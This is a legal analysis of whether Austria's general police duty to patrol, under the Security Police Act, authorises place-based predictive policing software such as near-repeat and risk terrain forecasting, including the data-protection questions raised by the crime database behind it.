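# Legal limits on patrol-steering software: can a general police duty to patrol authorise predictive policing?

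## How patrol-steering software works and what is disputed

Patrol-steering software produces forecasts that police forces use to decide where and when officers patrol. The forecasts are usually about places, such as how likely a burglary is in a certain group of streets over the coming week. The broader practice is called predictive policing. According to *Geospatial Predictive Policing* (Sommerer, 2017), police in Memphis began forecasting crime locations in 2005, and by 2017 about half of the German federal states were using, testing or researching such tools. Austria has its own forecasting tools, and the dispute there is largely about whether the police's general duty to patrol already covers patrols routed by a computer forecast, or whether parliament must first authorise them explicitly.

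In an ordinary case, a family comes home one evening to find the balcony door levered open and the jewellery gone. They call the police, and an officer enters the address, time and method of entry into the case system. By the next morning, the forecasting program has marked the surrounding streets on a map as having a raised risk of burglary for the next seven days. A shift supervisor sees the flagged area and sends a patrol car through it at dusk. The officers stop nobody, and residents notice at most a police car. The sight of the car may have deterred a second burglary, or none may have been likely anyway.

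### Near-repeat forecasting

The program in this case uses near-repeat forecasting, which relies on a pattern in burglary records. After a break-in, nearby homes face a higher risk for some days or weeks. According to Sommerer, this is because offenders tend to return to places near their earlier crimes. The method therefore suits offences that the same people commit repeatedly. *Algorithmische Polizeiarbeit* (Österreichisches Parlament, 2017), a briefing note for the Austrian parliament, gives car theft and burglary as examples.

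The best-known near-repeat program in the German-speaking countries is PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System), which the German company Institut für musterbasierte Prognosetechnik sells to police forces. *Useful forecasting tool*, on the Swiss trade site save.ch, describes how PRECOBS searches a force's own crime data for patterns typical of particular offenders. The state of Baden-Württemberg tried it in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart from October 2015 to April 2016. According to Gerstner (2023), who evaluated that trial for a Max Planck Institute, the software forecasts a raised probability of burglary in certain areas and generates an alarm, and the police then respond with measures on the ground.

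The simplest method only draws a buffer area around each new apartment burglary. *A comparative analysis to forecast apartment burglaries in Vienna, Austria* (Glasner, Johnson and Leitner, 2018) tested it against a method that follows longer chains of near repeats.

In an invented example, a town has 50,000 homes and ten burglaries a week. On average, a neighbourhood of 500 homes has 10 × 500 / 50,000 = 0.1 burglaries a week, or one every ten weeks. An analyst takes 400 old burglaries and counts the further burglaries in the same neighbourhood in the seven days after each one. She finds 88, an average of 88 / 400 = 0.22 per seven-day period. The expected number of burglaries in the week after a burglary is therefore slightly more than double the usual number, so the program flags the neighbourhood for seven days.

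An average of 0.22 follow-up burglaries per flagged week is still small. If they occur at random, about four in five flagged weeks (e^−0.22 ≈ 0.80) pass without another break-in even when no patrol comes. This is one reason why a quiet street is weak evidence about the forecast.

More elaborate versions add up the after-effects of several burglaries:

expected burglaries = base rate + what remains of the extra risk from each recent burglary

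The extra risk shrinks with distance and time. In the invented town, yesterday's burglary adds 0.12 to the base rate of 0.10, and a burglary ten days ago, whose effect has mostly worn off, adds 0.03, bringing the neighbourhood to 0.25. The model borrows from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby, but the arithmetic is sometimes simple. *Ich weiß, was du nächsten Sommer getan haben wirst* (Adensamer and Klausner, 2019), a critical survey of predictive policing in Austria, describes an algorithm of this family tested in Oakland whose central calculation amounted to a moving average.

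The police receive the forecasts as maps, which Sommerer describes as daily or weekly, with circles and rectangles marking the areas with a raised risk. The Swiss canton of Aargau has also published some of its burglary forecasts to residents through a phone app.

### Risk terrain modelling

Risk terrain modelling estimates the risk of burglary in a street from what is there, what is nearby and, in some versions, who lives there. It does not need a recent burglary to do this. Adensamer and Klausner report that when Austria's Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt) planned to use the method, its list of factors included nearby parks and bars, old building stock and average income by place of residence. Most of these data are public.

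An analyst lays a grid over the city and notes for each cell which of the factors are present. Then she checks how much more often past burglaries occurred where a factor was present than where it was absent. Suppose burglars struck 20 times a year for every 1,000 cells away from a park, and 30 times for every 1,000 cells near one. Being near a park then gets a weight of 30 / 20 = 1.5. Say the same comparison gives 1.4 for a bar around the corner and 2.0 for old housing. A cell with all of these scores 1.5 × 1.4 × 2.0 = 4.2, meaning 4.2 times the risk of a cell with none of them, while a cell that only has the park scores 1.5. If the police decide to flag everything above 3, the first cell goes on the map and the second does not. (A serious model estimates the weights jointly, because bars and old housing tend to share the same streets and the simple comparison would partly count them twice.)

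A reported crime a few streets away triggers a near-repeat flag, which lapses after some days. A terrain flag has no such trigger and can stay on the map as long as the park, the bars and the old houses remain. This difference matters legally because Adensamer and Klausner's central principle is that the police may restrict people's rights only on a particular occasion, namely a concrete danger or a suspicion. The choice of factors also matters, since software that uses income can flag a street partly because of what its residents earn. Sommerer's list of inputs in use or under discussion also includes nationality, migration background, religious affiliation and marital status at a given location.

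The meanings of the labels vary across the literature. Böttcher (2020), in *Predictive Policing*, treats the hot-spot method, which marks places where crime was concentrated in the past, as a separate place-based approach alongside the near-repeat and risk terrain approaches. Adensamer and Klausner treat "hot spots" and risk terrain modelling as two names for the same approach and classify PRECOBS under it. It is safer to classify a program by the data it uses than by what its makers or critics call it.

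### Forecasts about places and forecasts about people

Both methods produce place-based forecasts, which estimate how likely a type of crime is in a given area and period. Person-based forecasts are estimates about named people. The standard example is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which from 2013 listed people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. Sommerer reports that it held at least 1,500 names, including some people without a criminal record who were listed because of their contact with convicts. In Amsterdam the police keep a "Top400" of young people between twelve and twenty-four whose behaviour the city regards as a nuisance, although they have committed no serious offence. Van Brakel, in *Legal, Ethical, and Social Issues of AI and Law Enforcement in Europe*, writes that these young people get intensive counselling and that they and their families live under constant police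 surveillance.

Lawyers treat person-based and place-based forecasts differently because a person-based forecast needs personal data and affects a particular individual. Although Adensamer and Klausner would like predictive policing abandoned altogether, they accept that the Austrian patrol-planning methods affect neither the right to private life nor the right to data protection, because these methods use no personal data. Whether the same is true of the underlying police database is a separate question. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction by prohibiting systems that predict offending solely by profiling a person. *Algorithmic Policing*, an explainer by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, notes that this prohibition does not cover predictions about geographic areas.

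AlgorithmWatch does not think the line protects people very well. It argues that because officers in Germany may carry out identity checks without suspicion, everyone who lives in a flagged neighbourhood runs a higher risk of being checked, so a forecast about a place becomes a burden on its residents. This is plausible, but AlgorithmWatch gives no count of checks inside and outside flagged areas, so it is hard to know how large the burden is. The Austrian parliament's note contains a milder version of the same worry, that someone who happens to be in a flagged area may fall under suspicion for that reason alone.

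### What Austria has built, and what it uses now

Austria's patrol-steering software began with the Security Monitor (Sicherheitsmonitor), a database of crime reports at the Federal Criminal Police Office. It went into operation in 2004 and has had its own statutory rules since 2006. Adensamer and Klausner, who reconstructed the history from ministry reports, parliamentary answers and the press, found that economical patrol planning was among the database's purposes from the start. In 2007 the office and the research organisation Joanneum Research used the Monitor's data to build the Trend Monitoring System, which produces weekly forecasts for certain categories of crime. A ministerial answer to parliament dates the work on forecasting models from 2007, but Huberty, the head of the office's spatial crime analysis unit, dates it from 2004.

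Several publicly funded research projects followed. The most ambitious was CriPA (Crime Predictive Analytics), which ran from 2013 to 2015 and involved the Federal Criminal Police Office, Joanneum Research, the geoinformatics centre of the University of Salzburg and an institute for the sociology of law and crime. Press reports at the time described a mapping tool modelled on PRECOBS, with Vienna as the test area from spring 2015. The police did not adopt the model, but the project's leader said its results were used in police work.

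The University of Innsbruck's *Research on place-oriented predictive policing in Austria*, the page of a 2022 research project with access to the police analysts, describes CriPA, which the police dropped, as risk terrain modelling and says it never went into use because of data protection. Someone involved seems to have thought that forecasts of this kind raise a data protection question, whereas Adensamer and Klausner hold that they do not.

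In 2017 the interior minister told parliament that only one forecasting method was in use, to prevent burglaries. Adensamer and Klausner could not establish the legal basis for its use. In early 2019 Huberty announced that his office would use risk terrain modelling from that year on.

It is unclear what became of this plan, and no public record establishes which forecasting tools, if any, the Austrian police use in 2025 and 2026. The most specific evidence is the Innsbruck page from 2022, which refers to a near-repeat system "in place" for burglaries "at dawn". This probably means dusk, since the German *Dämmerung* can mean either and break-ins are typical of early winter evenings. According to the November 2022 update of the parliament's note, the Federal Criminal Police Office had been using predictive policing for some time and planned to expand it. The note is not independent evidence,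 however, because its source for this is the same 2019 magazine article in which Huberty made his announcement. *Mapping the Nation*, a book by the mapping company Esri, describes a "Crime Atlas" that the federal street-crime unit uses for a daily analysis. This may or may not be the system the Innsbruck researchers meant, since an analyst who looks for clusters of burglaries on such a map does by eye much of what a near-repeat program does automatically.

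The ministry's more recent statements concern artificial intelligence (AI) rather than forecasting software specifically. On 10 September 2025 the interior minister, Gerhard Karner (2025), listed two translation programs as the only AI in use in his ministry and mentioned pilot projects in development or testing, without naming them. On 24 October Karner (2025) wrote that the ministry used no AI for productive data analysis. These statements make the use of forecasting software unlikely only if Karner counted such software as AI. He probably would not have counted a program that draws a circle around each new burglary, since his list also omitted the commercial facial recognition software that, in the October answer, he confirmed the police use. BMI's *KI in der Polizeiarbeit*, a summer 2026 article in the ministry's magazine, did count fingerprint matching as AI in use. It described predictive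 policing as being tested internationally and named no Austrian tool.

Most likely, some near-repeat analysis of burglaries continues, by program or by hand, and risk terrain modelling either never started or ended quietly. The burglary figures also suggest this. IKF's *Modus Operandi*, a research institute's project page, gives 17,110 residential burglaries for 2014, 4,691 for 2021 and 6,930 for 2024. The 2024 figure is about 19 a day for the whole country, which is little data for any model that learns from repeats. Van Brakel reports that Karlsruhe and Stuttgart gave up PRECOBS because they had too little crime data for reliable predictions.

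The legal question still has practical consequences. The Security Monitor is still running, and in his October answer Karner lists it among the sources that local authorities may use to forecast danger at a particular place and so justify police cameras there. If the general duty to patrol is a sufficient legal basis for patrol-steering software, the ministry could start using a new program at any time without asking anyone.

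### Task, power, interference, and the dispute

Austrian police law, like German police law, distinguishes the tasks of the police from their powers over people. The main Austrian statute, the Security Police Act (Sicherheitspolizeigesetz, SPG), covers preventing danger and keeping public order.

- A *task* (Aufgabe) is a job that a statute gives the police, such as patrolling or averting danger; officers who drive down a street in order to be seen there are carrying out a task.
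- A *power* (Befugnis) is a statutory permission to interfere with someone's rights under stated conditions, and officers need one when they ask a passer-by for identity papers and she has to comply.
- An *interference* (Eingriff) is state action that restricts a person's legally protected right and therefore needs a legal basis: the woman who must stop and show her papers suffers one, while the man across the road who watches the patrol car go by does not.

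Karner applied the same scheme to cameras in his October answer. Video surveillance of a public place interferes with fundamental rights, so the authority must first check whether a milder measure would be enough. He gave a patrol as an example.

On the permissive reading, the police may use the software because their task is to patrol, they may use any lawful means that interferes with nobody's rights, and a forecast that moves a car from one street to the next interferes with nobody. On this view, the software also does little that is new. An officer of the Zurich city police told save.ch that PRECOBS does nothing that an experienced officer does not do, only much faster. *Predictive Policing* (Egbert and Krasmann, 2019), the report of a two-year ethnographic study, likewise describes a continuation of earlier data-led police work rather than a revolution. Among the critics, Adensamer and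 Klausner concede that steering patrols by software may be lawful, depending on how the police set it up. They object that new software can considerably extend what the police are able to do while the statute stays the same, and that it brings social risks, including a feedback loop in which patrols produce records that send more patrols to the same place. In their view, the democratic legislature should decide whether to accept this, and the police should not pre-empt that decision by buying a program. Both sides agree that an ordinary patrol is lawful. They disagree about whether a patrol in a flagged area is still ordinary for the people who live there, whether the data behind the forecast need their own legal basis, whether speed and scale can turn an old activity into a new one, and whether parliament has anything it must decide if no individual can point to a right that the police have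 restricted.

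## The legal case for relying on the duty to patrol

Written out in steps, the permissive argument runs as follows:

1. Patrolling is part of the police service (section 5(3) SPG).
2. To carry out their tasks, the police may use every lawful means that does not interfere with anyone's rights (section 28a(2)).
3. They need a specific power only for means that do interfere with someone's rights (section 28a(3)).
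4. Choosing where a patrol car drives interferes with nobody's rights.
5. The police therefore need no further legal basis for software that helps them choose.

JUSLINE's *§ 5 SPG Besorgung des Exekutivdienstes* and *§ 28a SPG Sicherheitspolizeiliche Aufgabenerfüllung*, two pages of an Austrian legal database, give the wording in force in October 2025, which supports the first three steps almost word for word. Section 5(4) requires the police to provide patrols within the districts of the provincial police directorates (Landespolizeidirektionen) and the district authorities. It doesn't specify which streets they patrol, at what hour or how often, so somebody has to decide. A supervisor who sends a car out at dusk because he remembers last winter's break-ins is also acting on a forecast.

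The government's original bill for the SPG, the Nationalrat's *Bundesgesetz über die Organisation der Sicherheitsverwaltung und die Ausübung der Sicherheitspolizei* (1991), gave the job of organising patrols to the provincial and district commands of the gendarmerie, the rural police force of the time. The same paragraph mentioned automated data processing for the commands' internal service. On a permissive reading, this suggests that the drafters expected police administration to move beyond paper. This is weak support, though, because they were more likely thinking of duty rosters than of crime forecasts.

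### Prevention by mere presence

The explanatory notes to the 1991 bill, which Adensamer and Klausner quote, also give two purposes for patrols. Patrols have a "preventive effect through mere presence", and they keep officers ready to step in faster when a danger becomes concrete. Both purposes fit the burglary case. The car at dusk may put off a burglar who sees it, and if a neighbour hears glass break, the officers are two streets away instead of across town.

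The second purpose is more useful to the permissive side. If patrols exist so that officers are already nearby when a danger becomes concrete, officers have to be on patrol before any concrete danger exists. Nobody can then sensibly require an incident as a condition for patrolling.

The notes also show why the statute keeps tasks and powers apart. A transitional act of 1929 had promised a federal law on police powers in the field of general security. When the government finally drafted one, it found so little existing law that it had to define what the police were supposed to do before it could define what they were allowed to do to people. The drafters described powers as permissions to use command and coercion, and a passing patrol car involves neither. But police work that involves neither may still require a power, because the same bill devoted a whole part to the use of personal data,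 which the police can collect without ordering anyone to do anything.

Kolonovits's lecture slides for law students in Vienna, *SPG-Teil 2*, list proportionality as a further condition for an interference. They give requests, information, warnings and reinforced patrols as examples of means that involve no interference.

The police must even give priority to means that do not interfere with rights. Under section 28a(3), they may interfere only if the SPG gives them a power to do so and other means are insufficient, or out of proportion to the interference that would otherwise be called for. If a few extra patrols would stop a run of burglaries, the police have to prefer them to measures that restrict people's rights. Kolonovits does not discuss software, but his example makes it hard to argue that more patrols in one particular street need a special power. This gives the permissive argument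 initial support if the software's only effect is to reinforce the patrols in that street.

### The same rule in German law

Each German federal state has its own police act, and these acts generally set out the tasks of the police separately from their powers. German lawyers do not infer a power from a task, so a provision that only assigns a task cannot justify interfering with anyone's rights, however sensible the interference would be. An officer cannot search a bag just because averting danger is her job. Such a provision is enough, however, for official action that interferes with nobody's rights, and driving on patrol is a standard example.

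Austria's legislature wrote the part of this rule that permits police action into section 28a(2), while in Germany that part is largely a matter of doctrine. An Austrian official can therefore cite the statute for a step in the argument that a German official has to support from legal commentaries. The exception for interference is equally strict in both countries.

Knobloch (2018) and the German parliament's technology assessment office both conclude that place-based forecasting is lawful because it interferes with nobody, so the police task is a sufficient legal basis. In Austria, Adensamer and Klausner's more cautious concession also rests on section 28a(2). The legal handbooks they cite here support the lawfulness of an ordinary patrol, which nobody contests.

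All these opinions depend on the fourth step, the claim that nothing in the process interferes with anyone's rights. The German conclusion also covers only forecasts about places, because the argument would fail at this step for a list of named people.

Section 28a(2) also requires the means to be "lawful", so a forbidden means does not become acceptable just because it does not interfere with rights. Adensamer and Klausner point out that the ban on discrimination by the police, part of the ministry's guidelines for officers, is relevant when police act on probabilities. A program that weighted nationality would have to satisfy that ban before the police could rely on section 28a(2) to use it. A program that counts burglaries per street would satisfy the ban more easily.

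### Whether patrolling is a task at all

The argument has a gap between its first and second steps. Section 28a(2) covers the means police use to carry out "the tasks assigned to them" in the SPG. Patrolling is obviously a police task in the everyday sense, but it is less clearly one in the structure of the statute.

The 1991 bill places section 5 in the part on how the security administration is organised and sets out the tasks in a separate part, which begins at section 19. JUSLINE's *§ 20 SPG Aufgaben im Rahmen der Aufrechterhaltung der öffentlichen Sicherheit* lists five public-security tasks: averting danger, preventive protection of legal interests, searches for wanted people and things, crime prevention advice, and settling disputes. Patrolling is not on the list. JUSLINE's *§ 27a SPG Besonderer Überwachungsdienst* adds the special surveillance of endangered people, things or undertakings,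 a task the authorities are to perform "within the framework of the patrol and surveillance service". This wording treats patrol as a way of carrying out a task.

On this reading, the permissive argument needs the further premise that patrolling the flagged area serves a task the statute assigns. For burglary that premise is easy to supply, because section 22(2), in JUSLINE's *§ 22 SPG Vorbeugender Schutz von Rechtsgütern*, obliges the authorities to prevent dangerous attacks on life, health, freedom, morality, property or the environment. But the duty applies only where such attacks are probable. A defender of the software who relies on section 22(2) has to show that they are, so the quality of the forecast becomes legally relevant.

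Section 27a probably does not mean that targeted patrols need a rule of their own. A critic might argue that it does, because the legislature set conditions there for patrols that watch over something in particular, including that the endangered person cannot or will not take reasonable precautions. But the section deals with identifiable objects of protection, such as an event or a threatened person, and a flagged area with several hundred homes is different in kind. It would also be odd if the police could patrol those streets at random but not because of last week's burglaries.

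### When the police need a concrete occasion

Adensamer and Klausner ask which statutory task could cover predictive policing when there is neither a suspicion nor a danger. They argue that the practice is unlawful if no task covers it. They examine the tasks and find that each depends on some actual event or circumstance.

Averting danger is the clearest case. JUSLINE's *§ 21 SPG Gefahrenabwehr* obliges the authorities to avert "general dangers" and to end dangerous attacks at once. The definitions are in JUSLINE's *§ 16 SPG Allgemeine Gefahr; gefährlicher Angriff; Gefahrenerforschung*. A general danger exists in only two situations:

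- there is a *dangerous attack*, meaning that someone threatens a protected interest by unlawfully committing an intentional offence of a listed kind, burglary included;
- three or more people have joined together with the intention of committing crimes on a continuing basis.

Preparation also counts as a dangerous attack if it is aimed at the offence, suited to it and close to it in time. A man levering at the balcony door is committing a dangerous attack, and a man who has just climbed the garden wall with a crowbar most likely is too. A map that gives these streets twice the usual risk for seven days does not describe anyone's conduct, so a flag cannot be a general danger under section 16.

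Investigating danger (Gefahrenerforschung) begins earlier, since its purpose is to find out where a danger comes from. But section 28a(1) still requires "specific facts" that justify assuming a dangerous situation, which Kolonovits reads as requiring concrete indications. A burglary reported last night is a specific fact. The lasting features that lead a risk terrain model to flag a place are also facts, but it is hard to see what dangerous situation they indicate.

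This leaves prevention under section 22(2) and the word "probable", which none of these provisions defines but which could be read as "more likely than not". In the invented town from the near-repeat example, a flagged neighbourhood of 500 homes has about a 20 per cent chance of another burglary within the week, against about 10 per cent in a normal week. On this reading, even a forecast that correctly identifies a doubled risk is far below the threshold.

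This reading cannot be right, because the answer depends on how large an area one draws, a problem that does not arise when the question is whether a particular person is about to commit a crime. In an ordinary week, the expected number of burglaries across seven such neighbourhoods, or 3,500 homes, is 0.7, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.7, or just over 50 per cent. For the whole town, with ten burglaries a week, it is practically certain. A burglary would then be "probable" in any sufficiently large district, even with no raised risk, and improbable on any single street, however many break-ins it had just had.

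The legal case is stronger if danger is judged by comparison with the normal case. Adensamer and Klausner quote the legal scholar Zerbes, who ties the early-stage police tasks to a special situation in which an acute danger "can develop more easily than in the normal case". A street in the week after a burglary fits that description well.

The wording of section 22(2) gives some support to the permissive side. Its first sentence, on prevention in general, requires only that attacks be probable. Its second sentence allows the authorities to plan measures with other institutions against a particular person who may commit a serious offence, but it requires specific facts, above all an earlier attack. The threshold is therefore higher for measures against a named individual, and the software's forecasts do not name anyone.

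The 1991 notes come closer to supporting near-repeat forecasting than one would expect. The drafters had to separate preventing crime from prosecuting it, which they found difficult where an offence already committed points to a risk of repetition. They concluded that removing this danger belongs to public security as long as the offender is unknown and likely to strike again. Section 22(3) reflects this by requiring the authorities, after a dangerous attack, to clarify the circumstances so far as this is necessary to prevent further attacks. A program that marks the streets around an unsolved burglary because burglars tend to come back is based on the same reasoning.

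That argument does not support risk terrain modelling, because there may be no earlier offence whose offender is still at large. One can still say that danger develops "more easily" there than elsewhere, but then a quarter of the city may permanently be in a special situation, and the word "special" no longer distinguishes anything. If the need for an occasion restricts patrol-steering software at all, it restricts this method.

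A patrol does not need the kind of occasion described in sections 16 and 28a(1). The drafters wanted officers on the streets before dangers became concrete, and section 5(4) requires patrols in quiet districts as well as busy ones. If every patrol had to meet the conditions for averting or investigating danger, most ordinary patrols would be unlawful. Critics can avoid that result by objecting to the analysis that comes before the patrol. On their account, searching a national crime database for danger is already an investigation, and investigations need specific facts. The reply is that the analysts are only planning patrols, and the statute on the Security Monitor, in JUSLINE's *§ 58a SPG Sicherheitsmonitor*, lists organising patrols among the purposes for which the authorities may process reported offences.

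Those who argue that the duty to patrol authorises predictive policing should not argue that a flag amounts to a danger. Under section 22(4), an authority that has reason to believe a dangerous attack on someone's property is imminent must, where possible, inform the people affected. If a flagged area met that standard, the police would have to warn every household in it each time it was flagged. If that result is absurd, then a flag is something less than an imminent attack, and the police cannot rely on it to use powers that require one.

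The Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), Austria's highest court for most administrative cases, drew a similar line long before the present dispute. According to the headnote in JUSLINE's *RS Vwgh 2000/6/29 96/01/1071* (2000), officers do not have to prove that a crime has occurred before they act against a dangerous attack. But frequent recorded offences at a place are not enough, and police may not raid dangerous places without a concrete occasion. The provisions at issue included the power to check identities. The ruling does not prevent police from driving patrol cars to such a place more often, but it does not allow the place's record to substitute for something officers observe there. A forecast is largely a processed version of that record.

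Even in the protection of the state against extremism, where Austrian police work starts earliest, the legislature still requires some grounds for action. Adensamer and Klausner note that the authorities may watch groups only if certain attacks are to be expected from their surroundings, and that action against a threatened attack requires a reasoned suspicion, not just a possibility. Their one counterexample is the law on airline passenger data, in force since 2018, which lets a unit at the Federal Criminal Police Office check the data of all passengers against set criteria without any suspicion. They call this a novelty in Austrian law. However, passenger records are personal data, so analysing them interferes with rights and needed a statute in any case. The example therefore supports the view that police need a statute to screen people without suspicion, but it is only weak evidence that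 they need one to map burglaries.

### Criminal procedure as an alternative basis

The Code of Criminal Procedure (Strafprozessordnung, StPO), under which the police investigate crimes, is even less suitable as a basis for forecasting. Proceedings begin with an initial suspicion (Anfangsverdacht), which has been defined by statute since 2014 and requires specific facts that allow the assumption that someone has committed an offence. Adensamer and Klausner report that, according to the materials to that amendment, there must be indications that can be verified and refuted. Without such indications, the public prosecutor must not open an investigation.

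According to the materials for the 2004 reform, the link to a suspicion is meant to protect people from becoming "the object of investigations" without a specific reason. The Supreme Court confirmed that purpose in 2012.

In the burglary case, the levered balcony door is easily enough to establish an initial suspicion, even with no known suspect. Officers can take fingerprints and question the neighbours, but the suspicion covers only that break-in. A burglary that may happen next Tuesday two streets away is not yet an offence, so there is no suspicion to verify or refute. An analyst could use the same software in an ordinary investigation to check whether five past burglaries look like the work of one offender, but using it to list streets for next week's patrols falls outside criminal procedure.

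The 1991 notes leave little doubt that preventing an offence, "however probable", is a task for the security police, because there is not yet anything for the criminal law to respond to. The legality of patrol-steering software therefore depends on the SPG, and it matters whether the people who run it are acting under the SPG at all.

### Which authority may run the software

Adensamer and Klausner's most concrete legal objection concerns the Federal Criminal Police Office, where the Austrian forecasting work described earlier took place. They read section 5 of the office's statute, the Bundeskriminalamt-Gesetz (BKA-G), to limit it to criminal-police tasks as defined in the StPO. They argue that if the office may investigate offences only on an initial suspicion, it should not develop or use programs that predict them, and they call the legal basis for doing so more than shaky.

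The text of the statute does not support the limit the objection assumes. The objection's reasoning is otherwise sound. Step two of the permissive argument covers only an authority carrying out its own tasks, so a body set up purely for criminal investigation could not rely on the uniformed police's duty to patrol.

The first paragraph of JUSLINE's *§ 5 BKA-G Vorbehalt der Erfüllung kriminalpolizeilicher Aufgaben* allows the interior minister to reserve certain criminal-police matters for himself, for instance where they need special training or equipment. The second defines criminal-police work as work that serves criminal justice, in particular solving offences under the StPO. Neither restricts the Bundeskriminalamt to such work.

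The decisive provision is section 4(3). JUSLINE's *§ 4 BKA-G Zentralstellenaufgaben des Bundeskriminalamtes* reproduces the version in force since 1 August 2021, under which the office handles matters of the security police *or* the criminal police that the minister has reserved for himself, unless he gives them to another unit. Crime prevention belongs to the security police. The sentence was already in the government's bill of 2001, the Nationalrat's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Sicherheitspolizeigesetz geändert und ein Bundesgesetz über die Einrichtung* (2001), so it was not added later to fix a defect that Adensamer and Klausner had found.

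That bill shows that its drafters intended the office to have both security-police and criminal-police tasks. They made it a unit of the ministry's Directorate-General for Public Security, and JUSLINE's *§ 1 BKA-G* still places it there. According to the explanatory notes, the advantage of this arrangement was that the office would "automatically" have all the powers that other statutes provide for security-police and criminal-police tasks, including permissions to use personal data. The notes describe the office's purpose as fighting crime across regions through both security-police measures and investigations for the courts. The bill also gave the office a task outside criminal investigation, which was to secure and, if necessary, destroy war material that people had found.

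The claim that the office has exclusively criminal-police tasks is therefore too strong. A narrower objection still stands, that the office may have the powers without having been given the task. Under section 4(3), it gets a security-police matter only if the minister has reserved it. The 2001 bill amended section 14(2) SPG so that the minister could reserve matters "in particular in the area of prevention", which would cover crime forecasting. Whether any minister has ever reserved it cannot be determined from the statutes alone.

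A reservation would need careful drafting. According to the 2001 notes, once the minister reserves a criminal-police matter, the other security authorities are no longer competent for it. If the same applies to prevention and the minister reserved "the prevention of burglary", he would take it away from patrol officers. To avoid this, he would have to reserve only the analysis and leave the patrols with the districts and provinces, where section 5(4) puts them.

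Matters can also reach the office less formally, through the ministry's division of duties, its internal plan of which unit does what. Under JUSLINE's *§ 2 BKA-G Organisation des Bundeskriminalamtes*, the director distributes among the office's units the matters that come to it under section 4 "and otherwise" under that plan. The office's crime analysis department started work in 2003, and Adensamer and Klausner report that its tasks included "future-oriented" analysis from the beginning. This suggests that the ministry has long regarded forecasting as properly assigned. However, long practice is weak evidence of a legal basis, and a published assignment would be much better.

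Even if the assignment were missing, the consequence for patrol-steering software would be modest, because the police could still use it without a vote in parliament. Section 58a addresses the security authorities jointly, so a provincial police directorate could run the same program on burglaries in its own area and send its own patrol cars. Alternatively, the minister could assign the work to the office, which, according to the 2001 notes, can give instructions to the authorities below it.

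## Whether the data behind a forecast need their own legal basis

A patrol car on a public street may interfere with nobody's rights, but the forecast used to send it there is based on police records of break-ins at people's homes. Most finished forecasts in Austria contain no personal data, but the database behind them does, so Adensamer and Klausner are wrong to say that the Austrian methods use none. They add that the methods mainly serve to plan patrols, but a record about a family is personal data whatever the police use it for.

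Section 1 of the Austrian Data Protection Act (Datenschutzgesetz, DSG), which has constitutional rank, lets authorities restrict the right to secrecy of personal data only on the basis of a statute. If the police use personal data at any point between the burglary report and the map, they need a statute for that use, even if they need none for the patrol itself. The fourth step of the permissive argument concerns only where a car drives, so it doesn't justify using the data.

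### Who is identifiable at each step

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which sets data protection rules for police work, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if the police or anyone else could identify them, even indirectly, by means they are reasonably likely to use. Whether data count as personal can therefore change as burglary records are turned into a forecast.

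When a family reports a burglary, the officer records their name and address, what is missing and how the burglar got in. The police need these details to investigate, and the law of criminal procedure clearly covers this initial use.

The officer in charge of the case then enters the offence in the Security Monitor. According to the explanatory notes in Parlament Österreich's *1188 der Beilagen XXII. GP*, the 2005 government bill on the Monitor's statutory rules, the names of victims and suspects are left out, but company and brand names are included so that analysts can spot a series of break-ins at the same firm. Even without the names of victims and suspects, the notes say, a crime scene can itself be personal data if it is a single-family house, because the address points to the owner.

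The police can identify most burglary victims in the Monitor, including those who live in blocks of flats. If a record leaves out the door number, an address in a block of forty flats does not identify a household by itself, but each record also has a file number, which an officer with access to the case system can use to find the family. The Vienna police also treat the Monitor as a collection of personal data. Landespolizeidirektion Wien's *Information zu der gemeinsamen Verarbeitung „Sicherheitsmonitor“ gemäß § 43 Datenschutzgesetz (DSG)* (2019) informs the public of its rights of access, correction and erasure, and lists IBM and Microsoft among the companies that process the data on the authorities' behalf.

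The Monitor also holds the number, nationality, sex and age of any suspects. Whether these details identify someone without the case file depends on the place. Suppose half of all residents are male, one in a hundred is 17, and one in fifty has a particular foreign nationality. In a city of 300,000, the description of a 17-year-old male with that nationality fits about 300,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 30 people. In a village of 1,000 it fits 0.1 people on average, so if such a boy lives there at all, he is most likely the only one. (The real suspect may have come from somewhere else, in which case the villagers would suspect the wrong boy.)

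A near-repeat program needs little beyond the crime records. Risk terrain modelling also uses data about the surroundings. The difficult case is average income, which is anonymous in a district with thousands of residents but not always in a very small area. If three households in a grid cell have an average income of 50,000 euros, a neighbour who knows that two of them earn 30,000 and 40,000 can work out that the third earns 80,000 (3 × 50,000 − 30,000 − 40,000). Statistical offices usually suppress figures for such small groups, so the problem is unlikely to arise with official data.

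Calculating a forecast uses personal data, even though the result may be anonymous. A near-repeat program measures the distances between crime scenes to detect whether burglaries cluster, so it has to read their locations. Even a program that only counts burglaries per grid cell must read each address once to assign it to a cell. Risk terrain modelling also uses personal data, because its weights come from the locations of past burglaries.

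The police could separate counting from forecasting. One office would count the burglaries in each cell and give the forecasting program only the counts, without any addresses. Only the counting would then use personal data.

The finished map is usually the least problematic part, since a forecast for a neighbourhood of 500 homes concerns nobody in particular. But a rural grid cell may contain a single farmhouse, and a raised burglary risk for that cell is then information about one household. It concerns the residents as possible victims, which is less serious than listing them as suspects, but they might still object if their insurer obtained it.

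A forecast map can also reveal past victims. If the program draws a circle around each new burglary, anyone with the map can find the burgled home at the centre. A police force that publishes forecasts, as the canton of Aargau has done, can avoid this by flagging whole grid cells or blocks of streets.

So Adensamer and Klausner concede too much when they treat the whole process as free of personal data. They give up the critics' most straightforward argument for requiring a statute, although Austria does have one.

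### What section 58a permits

Section 58a SPG has one very long sentence and two short ones. In the version that JUSLINE reproduces, in force since 25 May 2018, it contains the following rules:

- The security authorities may process the data as joint controllers, which means that they share legal responsibility for them.
- They may do so to organise the patrol and surveillance service, to avert danger and to prevent dangerous attacks, "also by means of crime analysis".
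- The section covers every reported intentional offence that the authorities must prosecute on their own initiative.
- The permitted data are the offence and its circumstances, the place and time, the brand or company affected, the four details about suspects, and the file number, police unit and officer in charge.
- Only people who work on sexual offences may query the records of those offences, and the authorities must delete all data after 18 months.

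The section thus lists all the data a near-repeat program needs about the levered balcony door. It leaves open whether "crime analysis" includes calculating where the next burglary is likely.

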